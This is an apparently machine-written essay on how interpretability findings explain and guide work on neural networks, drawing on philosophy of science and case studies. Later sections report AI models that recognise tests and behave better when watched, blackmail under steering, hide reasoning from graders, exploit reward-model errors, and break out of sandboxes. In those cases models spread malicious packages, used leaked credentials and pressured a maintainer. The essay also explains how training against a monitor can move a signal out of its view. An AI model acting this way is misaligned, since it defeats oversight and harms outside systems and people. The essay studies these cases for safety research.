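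Laws can still describe parts of a mechanism, as Ohm's law does for some of the currents in nerve signalling. But Machamer and colleagues point out that no law describes how proteins bind to particular regions of DNA. A mechanism also supports claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as how a protein would differ if one base in the DNA were different. Machamer and colleagues conclude that we gain nothing by supposing that a further law underlies these activities.

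The best circuit explanations describe entities and their activities. In the indirect-object circuit, the entities are attention heads, which detect a repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves out what the layers of neurons between the heads do.

Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Someone who wants to rely on a circuit also has to know which conditions count as the same, including whether a longer prompt or another week of training changes how the circuit works. A description of the circuit's steps may suggest which conditions these are, but it doesn't specify them.

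### Regularities that depend on history

Beatty argues that biology has no laws of its own. On this view, a generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different.

The Krebs cycle, a series of eight chemical reactions that cells use to get energy from food, shows the difference between a fact of chemistry and a result of evolution. Given certain substances, enzymes and temperatures, the reactions will occur regardless of what happened in the past. Organisms that use oxygen rely on these reactions because of evolution, and there are exceptions. Some organisms have a route that bypasses two of the eight steps.

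Mendel's first law is another case. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, and under the law each copy ends up in half of the organism's eggs or sperm. But genes also influence how eggs and sperm form, so natural selection can change the ratio, and some copies do get into more than half.

Beatty distinguishes a weaker and a stronger kind of contingency. In the weaker kind, a common trait becomes rare when circumstances change. In the stronger kind, evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point under the same selection pressures, because mutations are random and there may be several good ways to adapt to one environment.

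Both kinds have parallels in neural networks. A statement about what a network with given parameters will output is like the chemistry of the Krebs cycle, since it holds however the parameters came about. A statement that language models contain heads that copy names is more like the claim that organisms use the cycle, because it describes what training happened to produce, which more training can change. Training on the same data and objective can also produce different results, since the starting parameters are random and a task may have more than one good solution, as *The Clock and the Pizza* appeared to show for modular addition.

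The biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently every time someone replayed it, but nobody can replay evolution to check. Researchers can retrain a small neural network hundreds of times and count how often each solution appears, so they can measure how contingent a mechanism is, at least in networks that take little compute to train.

Some philosophers have tried to defend biological laws by adding conditions to them. Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that an organism to which a law doesn't apply can't show that the law is false. Mendel's law might become "in such-and-such circumstances, organisms pass on each copy half the time", and the exceptions would fall outside it. The equivalent for networks would be "transformers of this design, trained on this kind of text, learn to copy names in this way". But if networks have Beatty's stronger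 kind of contingency, the outcome can vary between training runs that meet all the conditions, and such a rule can give only a probability. Sober (1997) agrees that there are no empirical laws of evolution but disputes Beatty's reasons.

In *Pragmatic laws*, Mitchell replies that contingency varies in kind and degree, so we shouldn't sort everything into laws and accidents. Mendel's law depends on less stable conditions than the conservation of energy does, but it is still far more dependable than the fact that all the coins in someone's pocket are copper.

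### Invariance under intervention

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, also rejects the choice between law and accident and proposes a more specific test. A generalisation can explain something if it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under some range of interventions on the variables it relates. An intervention to test whether X causes Y must change X in a way that lets Y change only as a result of the change in X.

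A spring is the simplest example. Within limits, it pulls back with a force F = −kX, where X is the distance it has been stretched and k is its stiffness. If k is 200 newtons per metre, stretching the spring by 10 centimetres gives a force of 20 newtons, and 20 centimetres gives 40. Stretching it too far deforms or breaks it, and the equation fails. Many other springs don't follow the equation at all. Woodward thinks the equation still explains this spring's force within its range, although not very deeply. A theory of the spring's internal structure would explain more deeply because it would cover more changes, including the ones that break the spring.

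Woodward applies the same reasoning to Mendel's law. Suppose a gene variant makes up a share q of all copies of the gene in a population, and p = 1 − q is the share of the other variant. Organisms with two copies of the first variant leave fewer offspring, by a fraction w. If organisms mate at random and Mendel's law holds, the change in q over one generation is

Δq = −wpq² / (1 − wq²)

With q = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the variant's share falls by about 2.6 percentage points. If w were 0.4, it would fall by about 5.6 points. The equation explains the decline by showing how fast it would have been under other conditions. This explanation requires the 50:50 ratio to hold in this population when q and w change. It works even though the ratio fails for some genes in other species and natural selection might one day end it here.

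A regularity can be widespread and long-lasting without being invariant. Every region of space has background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This regularity is extremely stable, but warming one region wouldn't warm the others, because conditions in the early universe produced the radiation everywhere. Probes can find similar regularities in neural networks. In BERT's final layer, for example, they found information about where phrases start that the model barely used. Woodward's test separates the relationships that a network uses from by-products like this one, and ablation and patching serve the same purpose.

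Of these accounts, invariance seems to fit trained networks best. Researchers can give a covering-law explanation of an output, but it is almost useless, and identifying a mechanism doesn't tell them the conditions under which it works. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, stresses that invariance, unlike lawfulness, comes in degrees. Researchers can therefore report that a finding held for new prompts and a different random seed but failed in a larger model, without deciding whether it is a law. *Why do temporary invariances explain in biology and the social sciences?* describes the invariance account as increasingly attractive to philosophers of those fields.

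Researchers still need mechanisms, because knowing how something works helps them guess what will break it. They also need more than an explanation in Woodward's sense, which only has to cover what would happen to the system being explained if someone changed it. A finding can therefore fully explain one model and have no bearing on its successor, so an engineer who plans to reuse a monitor has to test separately whether the finding holds across models.

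### How networks differ from physical systems

Physicists had to infer the equations of electromagnetism from experiments, whereas AI developers write down the equations of a network and its training themselves. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into them: the architecture, the data, an objective that measures performance, and a rule for updating the parameters. The basic rule, gradient descent, is

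θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all parameters after t steps, L is the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Researchers can inspect everything in the equation. Simon and colleagues conclude that complexity, rather than hidden information, is the obstacle to a theory.

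But knowing the equation isn't enough to predict what a network will learn. Thomson needed only a few numbers about a cable to predict its delay. Predicting the result of training from the equation requires the random starting parameters and every training example, and the only known way to do it exactly is to run the training. Much of what a language model learns reflects patterns in human writing, and nobody has a theory of those patterns.

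Measurement is also easier, because researchers can copy a network exactly and record every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" because, despite these advantages, researchers still have to study networks much as naturalists study organisms. They compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell but still does not understand the animal.

Most models are used for only a short time, which limits these advantages. A team that spends a year studying one language model may finish after most people have stopped using it, and the team's findings will then be useful only if they still hold despite whatever the company changed in its newer models.

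Training can also spoil measurements. Suppose a network stores a signal s in the first of two activations, so that h = (s, 0), and the next layer adds the two together. A monitor that reads the first activation will report s correctly. If developers then penalise the network during training whenever the monitor gives a high reading, the network might lose the signal, as they intended. But it might instead move the signal to the second activation, so that h = (0, s). The monitor would then read zero, but the sum would still be s and the network would behave as before.

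Economists know a similar problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. This can happen even if developers leave the monitor out of the training objective. If they retrain whenever a model fails a test and keep the first version that passes, they are selecting for passing, and some versions that pass may still have the flaw the test was meant to detect. Physical systems don't create this difficulty, since a cable's resistance doesn't depend on which reading engineers prefer. A measurement on a network can therefore be accurate for years and then fail once someone trains against it. Researchers who report such a measurement should state whether it influenced training.

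### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how parameters move during training, much as physical mechanics describes how objects move. The theory would mostly predict averages and totals, not the value of each parameter. They point to five kinds of progress: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

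Deep linear networks are an example of the exactly solvable kind. They have several layers but no nonlinear steps, so the whole network only multiplies its input by a matrix. Even so, it learns in stages. The smallest version has two parameters and computes w₂w₁x, and its task is to output sx. If the two parameters start out small and equal, and the learning rate is very low, then the product a = w₁w₂ changes at the rate

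da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning starts slowly because a is small, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches the target s. If a starts at 0.01, the network gets halfway to s = 4 after 0.75 units of time and halfway to s = 1 after 2.3 units. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under certain assumptions, larger linear networks learn many such patterns independently, with the strongest first. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

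Work on training settings is already useful in practice. The best learning rate normally changes as networks get wider, so developers had to search for it again at each size. Theorists studied what happens as the width goes to infinity and found a way to scale the settings that keeps the best learning rate almost constant. Developers can now find the best learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

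The recurring patterns are the most relevant to interpretability. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks trained on different data, even when one is trained on images and another on text, also tend to develop similar representations as they get larger and better. The measured similarity depends heavily on the method of comparison, and Simon and colleagues list the choice of method as an open problem.

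Some researchers suggest a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. They also mention a psychology, which would study a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Physics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

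A physics of neural networks could help interpretability, which is more like biology, in two ways. First, it could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted, such as that features correspond to directions or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. A theory might derive these assumptions from the data and the training process, and show when they fail. Second, it could explain why a mechanism forms at all. Simon and colleagues hope such a theory will play the role in interpretability that evolution plays in biology. Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists findings to explain. Theorists have already begun to study why networks use Fourier features for tasks like modular addition.

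This plan is reasonable, but much of it has yet to be carried out. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still train networks using methods found largely by trial and error. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. That may make the partnership difficult, because the networks that interpretability researchers understand best are small.

### What a scaling law predicts

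Scaling laws are the best-known regularities in deep learning. They relate a model's test loss, its average prediction error on new data, to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Within a family of architectures, each relationship is close to a power law. For size, this means

L(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained.

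Suppose a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 4.00 and one with 100 million has a loss of 3.18 (these numbers are invented). The tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.795, which makes α about 0.1. If the law continues to hold, every further tenfold increase will do the same, so a model with a billion parameters should have a loss of about 2.53, and one with ten billion should have about 2.01. A developer can use such estimates to decide, before training a larger model, whether it is worth the cost.

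The scaling law passes Woodward's test over the range of sizes people have tried, because changing a model's size changes its loss by about the predicted amount. So the law explains why a larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one of the same family, but it doesn't identify any mechanism in either model.

One proposed explanation for scaling laws assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network that has learned the n most common skills fails only when it needs a rarer one, and the frequencies of all the rarer skills add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). If larger networks learn proportionally more skills, the loss follows a power law in network size. The result is the same whatever the skills are and however the network performs them.

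Simon and colleagues mention other candidate explanations, including superposition and the geometry of the data. Nobody yet knows which is right, and no theory can reliably predict α in realistic settings. The same curve is therefore compatible with several accounts of what happens inside the network.

A scaling law also describes average loss, which can hide rare abilities just as it can hide damage to rare passages. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a certain skill, and learning it raises the model's probability for the right token from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.00046. A team couldn't tell from the scaling law whether the model had acquired a dangerous skill.

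### The 2/η stability limit

Another regularity concerns the learning rate and can be derived in a few lines. Suppose a network has only one parameter θ, and its loss is the quadratic L(θ) = ½λθ². The lowest point is at θ = 0, and λ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηλθ(t) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t)

Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The parameter approaches zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be less than 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20.

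| Curvature λ | Factor per step | θ after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Approaches zero |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Overshoots but approaches zero |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Bounces forever |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | Moves further and further away |

A quadratic loss with many parameters can be split into separate directions that each behave like this, so the direction with the greatest curvature becomes unstable first. Researchers call its curvature the sharpness. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.)

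In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness while training image classifiers with three architectures. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. Sharpness typically rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the level at which sharpness settles, and their experiments showed this relationship.

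The quadratic calculation predicts the limit but not what happens there, since it implies that training at the limit is about to diverge. Real losses aren't exactly quadratic, and later work found that as the oscillations grow, they push the parameters towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. It is less clear why sharpness rises in the first place. Theorists can prove that it does in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The account is also less complete for training that uses small batches of examples or adapts the step size during training.

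Remarkably, this simple calculation can predict a property of a network with millions of parameters, but the limit it gives, 2/η, depends only on the learning rate η. If developers trained one network to recognise animals and another to classify film reviews, both with full-batch gradient descent and η = 0.1, the sharpness of both should settle near 20. Measuring the sharpness wouldn't show which network was which or how either one worked.

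Both regularities hold across changes that would alter a circuit, such as a new random seed, because they leave out almost everything that a circuit describes. They are still useful for planning and checking a training run. Simon and colleagues think that curvature may also affect which features a network learns, but how is an open question. If theorists worked this out, a law of this kind could at least help researchers judge which mechanisms to expect.

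### Whether compact explanations exist

A trained network might have mechanisms that people can understand even if it has no laws. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that networks have such mechanisms. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that is hard to trace to particular parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

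They also argue from size. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, which is about a kilobyte, or a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same. Geoffrey Hinton argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

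This argument works well against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less well against a short explanation of one behaviour. For example, the Clock is a short and fairly accurate explanation of how one network does modular addition. An explanation can also be much shorter than the thing it explains because it leaves out details. Someone might explain how a language model looks up facts without listing the facts.

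The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to deal with situations that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave out these situations, which are often where the risks are. An account that covers 95% of a model's behaviour could be excellent science and still miss the prompt a safety team is worried about.

In an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them, for instance to make a model more honest. They argue that individual parts matter less than their organisation, since models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers. They also quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances". This fits well with Woodward's test,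 which applies whether a variable is a single neuron or a pattern across thousands. If pushing activations along a direction makes answers more honest over a wide range of prompts, the relationship can explain and guide action even if nobody knows the circuit behind it. But high-level patterns can also fail in unusual cases.

Simon and colleagues think that simple regularities lie beneath the complexity of neural networks. A theory doesn't have to describe everything: the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas obey a simple law although nobody can follow its molecules. Simon and colleagues also expect theories of small pieces of deep learning to be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Their argument answers the claim that complexity makes theory impossible, but it doesn't help with rare failures, which a theory of averages leaves out by design.

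Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead define structure as compressibility. A system has structure if a description of the process that generates it is shorter than a list of the observations. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions. They expect that researchers can similarly compress the workings of a network that generalises well.

A compressed description of a network isn't enough to understand it, just as nobody understands a document better by reading its zip file. Networks may also memorise some answers or rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts, and then there may be little structure to find. Most seriously, a network could use "alien concepts", which matter to its computation but which people could never understand, even with a good explanation.

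Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts aren't a serious obstacle. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability can't achieve its aims unless at least the weak form is true. They leave arguing for it to future work, along with defining which systems belong to the class and how to measure "most".

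The principle also allows people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, so an explanation that took a team ten years to read would satisfy it. Hendrycks and Hiscott ask whether a person can grasp an explanation with ordinary short-term memory. Both sides could therefore be right. People might eventually be able to understand everything important in a large model, but not quickly enough to use that understanding while the model is still in service.

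How long an explanation has to be also depends on how accurate it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Researchers could measure how much longer an explanation becomes with each gain in accuracy. Suppose ten attention heads account for 90% of a model's answers on some task, but accounting for 99% takes a thousand parts and 99.9% takes a million. The explanation would then be short enough for rough steering but too long to support a safety guarantee.

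## How have interpretability findings fared when people acted on them?

Researchers and engineers have used incomplete findings about neural networks to edit models, screen requests, change behaviour and investigate incidents, with mixed results. To judge these results, we need to know what people could have achieved without each finding. If a simpler method that ignores the finding works just as well, the success is weak evidence that the finding is correct.

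### Editing a stored fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that rewrites one fact in a language model by changing the weights in a single layer of neurons. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
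2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those activations carry.

If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 54% of a full recovery. The effect was largest on average in fairly early layers, so ROME edits one of those layers.

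Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts how well individual facts can be edited. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

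ROME edits to layer 6 did slightly worse on the facts that tracing locates there, with a correlation of −0.13. If ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, the edits should have worked best on those facts. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers people usually edit.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures may understate how well tracing predicts success, because there was little variation to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. However, they reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success,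 models and datasets, so the lack of variation is unlikely to fully explain tracing's poor result.

Tracing can be right about where a fact is stored even if editing works just as well elsewhere. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle" when the prompt mentions the Space Needle, and layer 15 adds nothing to any city. Tracing would correctly pick out layer 5. But someone could edit layer 15 so that it adds 10 to the score for "Rome", and the model would then answer "Rome", because the output depends on the total and layer 5 still adds only 4 for "Seattle".

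Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. In one, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing predicted success there, but the choice of layer mattered far more. An engineer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

ROME therefore worked even though part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. Many studies had tested a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changed, but a successful edit doesn't show that editing elsewhere would have failed. An edit can also leave information in other layers, which matters if someone wants to remove it, as with a person's address. In the example above, layer 5 would still promote "Seattle" after the edit, and a differently worded prompt might lead the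 model to output it again.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would be more robust than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Its 2025 paper, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, tested this prediction on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts from datasets not used in training.

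Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, the classifier did well on familiar data but distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. One likely reason is that a probe can use any direction in the activations, whereas the SAE-based classifier can use only what the SAE reconstructs.

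Without the comparison with an ordinary probe, the 20-feature classifier would have seemed a success, because it detected most of the harmful prompts it was trained to recognise. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that the team had also been measuring the wrong thing. It had tracked how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a small improvement would allow people to do. The team still finds SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things in a model. An ordinary probe can't do this because someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

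Probes have since moved into products. The first probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini did badly on long prompts. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a probe gives every token a score from 0 to 1 and takes the average. If a harmful request consists of 50 tokens that each score 1, and all other tokens score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.005 in one of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead gives 1 in both cases, though a single misleading token can then cause a false alarm. One of their new designs replaces averaging with a maximum, but good performance also depended on training with varied data.

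Kramár and colleagues also got the best accuracy for a given cost by pairing a probe with a language model that reads and classifies the prompt. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it can classify the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to the more expensive language model. In this system, interpretability mostly reduces cost, which is a real benefit when a company screens every request.

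### Choosing what to steer

To steer a model with a feature, researchers first have to find one that affects the behaviour in question. Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 that the usual descriptions, which cover what a feature responds to and which words it promotes, are a poor guide. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to green things and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

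The researchers saw the difference when they looked at which later features each one influences. The first feature mainly feeds into features for hex codes, the strings that represent colours on web pages, so they predicted that it would matter for a question about hex codes. When they asked for the hex value of green and inhibited the first feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

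They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. The score was (r − 1) / (n − 1), where r is the rank Opus gave to the right feature and n is the number of candidates, so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

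When Opus saw only the texts that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promoted gave 0.446, and also adding the connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. In a group of four, the connections moved the right feature from an average position of about 2.3 to about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Someone who steered with the top-ranked feature would still often choose the wrong one. The test was also easier than real work in that every group contained a feature that worked.

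Researchers used the same method to pick out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. This feature was connected to features about acting out of desperation, while the others were connected to features about merely discussing it. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. It resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened the chosen feature, but not when they strengthened the others.

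This shows that the feature can produce blackmail, but not that it would be the cause if Haiku blackmailed someone without steering. As with the dormant pathway in GPT-2, strengthening a feature can create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. Before using the feature as a monitor, a safety team would have to check that it activates before misbehaviour that nobody induced.

Removing activity that is already present gives better evidence about what happens in a normal run. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in the *Circuits Updates* for November 2025. They used 129 two-choice questions that Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Harm-detection features were interacting with refusal features, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a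 single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model evidently still had the information it needed to answer.

### Steering in a pre-release assessment

The best-known practical use of steering was in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted it and reran the tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

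The company couldn't easily have measured this from behaviour alone. Researchers can make tests more realistic, but a capable model may still recognise them as tests. Steering gave the company a second measurement without a new set of tests, and it didn't require finding a circuit or fully explaining how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda presents the episode as a case study that influenced his thinking about the field.

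Still, 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the rate without that recognition might be higher. Steering can also make behaviour worse by disturbing other parts of the computation, so such experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same size, as in the sentiment study. The more reliable conclusion is that the original 0% depended on the model recognising the tests.

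The experiment also leaves the model's motive unknown. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers didn't consider this behaviour malicious, since people also tend to behave better when watched. Both descriptions are consistent with the rise from 0% to 8%. The difficulty remains with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared to recognise tests more often than its predecessor.

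### Searching for a hidden objective

A fairer way to test what interpretability contributes is to hide something in a model and see who can find it, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how it had been trained.

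Three teams found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed, but it could only prompt the model and read its replies, while the others had the model's weights and training data.

This shows that access matters, but not how much interpretability contributed to the success. A team with the training data might have found the objective without examining any activations. To separate the effects of the weights and the data, the researchers would have needed several teams with only the weights and several with only the data. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate for any method.

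The hidden objective may have been easier to find than a natural one would be, because the researchers inserted it partly by training the model on documents that described the reward models' errors. The training data, and probably the activations, therefore contained explicit traces of it. An objective that developed gradually, without anyone writing about it, might not leave such clear traces.

### Investigating real incidents

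In 2026, investigators could study misbehaviour they had not planted. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It did not use interpretability to find them. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to about 481 million. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed.

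In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that all of this was a simulation.

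In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its investigators used several methods, some of which used the model's activations.

| What the investigators did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Showed each piece of evidence to a separate copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original reasoning clearly did so for 1% |
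| Reran a key step with stronger signs that the internet was real | The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but left its permitted area about as often |
| Reran it with a line stating outright that the host was real | The model never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Reminded the model to attack only the named targets | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, and 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
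| Looked for words of doubt in activations where the text described a simulation | They appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text |
| Described the activations in words at 234 such actions | The description indicated that something was real in 44 cases (19%) |

The first four rows, which involve only text and behaviour, show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, that it interpreted the evidence differently during the task, and that moderately strong evidence didn't change what it did. Anthropic's two main conclusions, that the model's reasoning was biased and that the model was reckless, would stand without any analysis of its activations.

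The last two rows concern whether the model had doubts it didn't express. Anthropic describes this evidence as weakly suggestive and inconclusive on its own. The word comparison has a control, but the difference is only 3.4 percentage points. The 19% comes from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that can invent details. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often the tool describes things as real when the model is working in an actual simulation and has no reason for doubt.

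Some of the descriptions also have a more ordinary explanation. In one case, Mythos 5 referred to a payment page as simulated, while the tool's description was that a real page had loaded. The page was real, so the activations may just have carried information about it. In that case, someone could read the truth from the activations even if the model had never drawn that conclusion and suppressed it. As with the sentiment direction, showing that the model used the information would require an intervention.

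Anthropic raises a similar doubt about another result. The investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause harm, and examined 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. In 103 of these (4%), the tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification and would probably have continued, so the descriptions may only restate the text.

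A second incident provided a better comparison. An internal research model had broken into the systems of outside companies, believing or at least writing that they belonged to a replica of the internet. Investigators asked it whether it would continue if it knew the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it went on with the task. The tool found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Those answers are the right kind of control, but the strength of the comparison depends on how many there were. If signs of rationalisation occurred in them at the same rate of about 5%, a sample of 60 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

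Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both are reliable only if the model can identify why it acted and reports this honestly, which was in doubt. Reading activations and rerunning edited transcripts avoid this problem. So far, the reruns have been much more informative, partly because they are interventions and partly because they produce an action that anyone can check.

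Internal evidence may have added more in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that while the model was breaking rules, Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the system grading it but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, so someone who read only the scratchpad would have missed it.

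In a later case, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) and Anthropic analysed the incident independently and published their accounts on the same day in October. Comparing the two analyses may show readers which conclusions depend on who did the work, although two is far fewer than the 70 in the brain-imaging study.

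### Why two leading teams changed direction

Experiences like these have divided researchers over what interpretability should aim for. Google DeepMind announced a change of direction in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain the change by arguing that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, while partial understanding has already been useful. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

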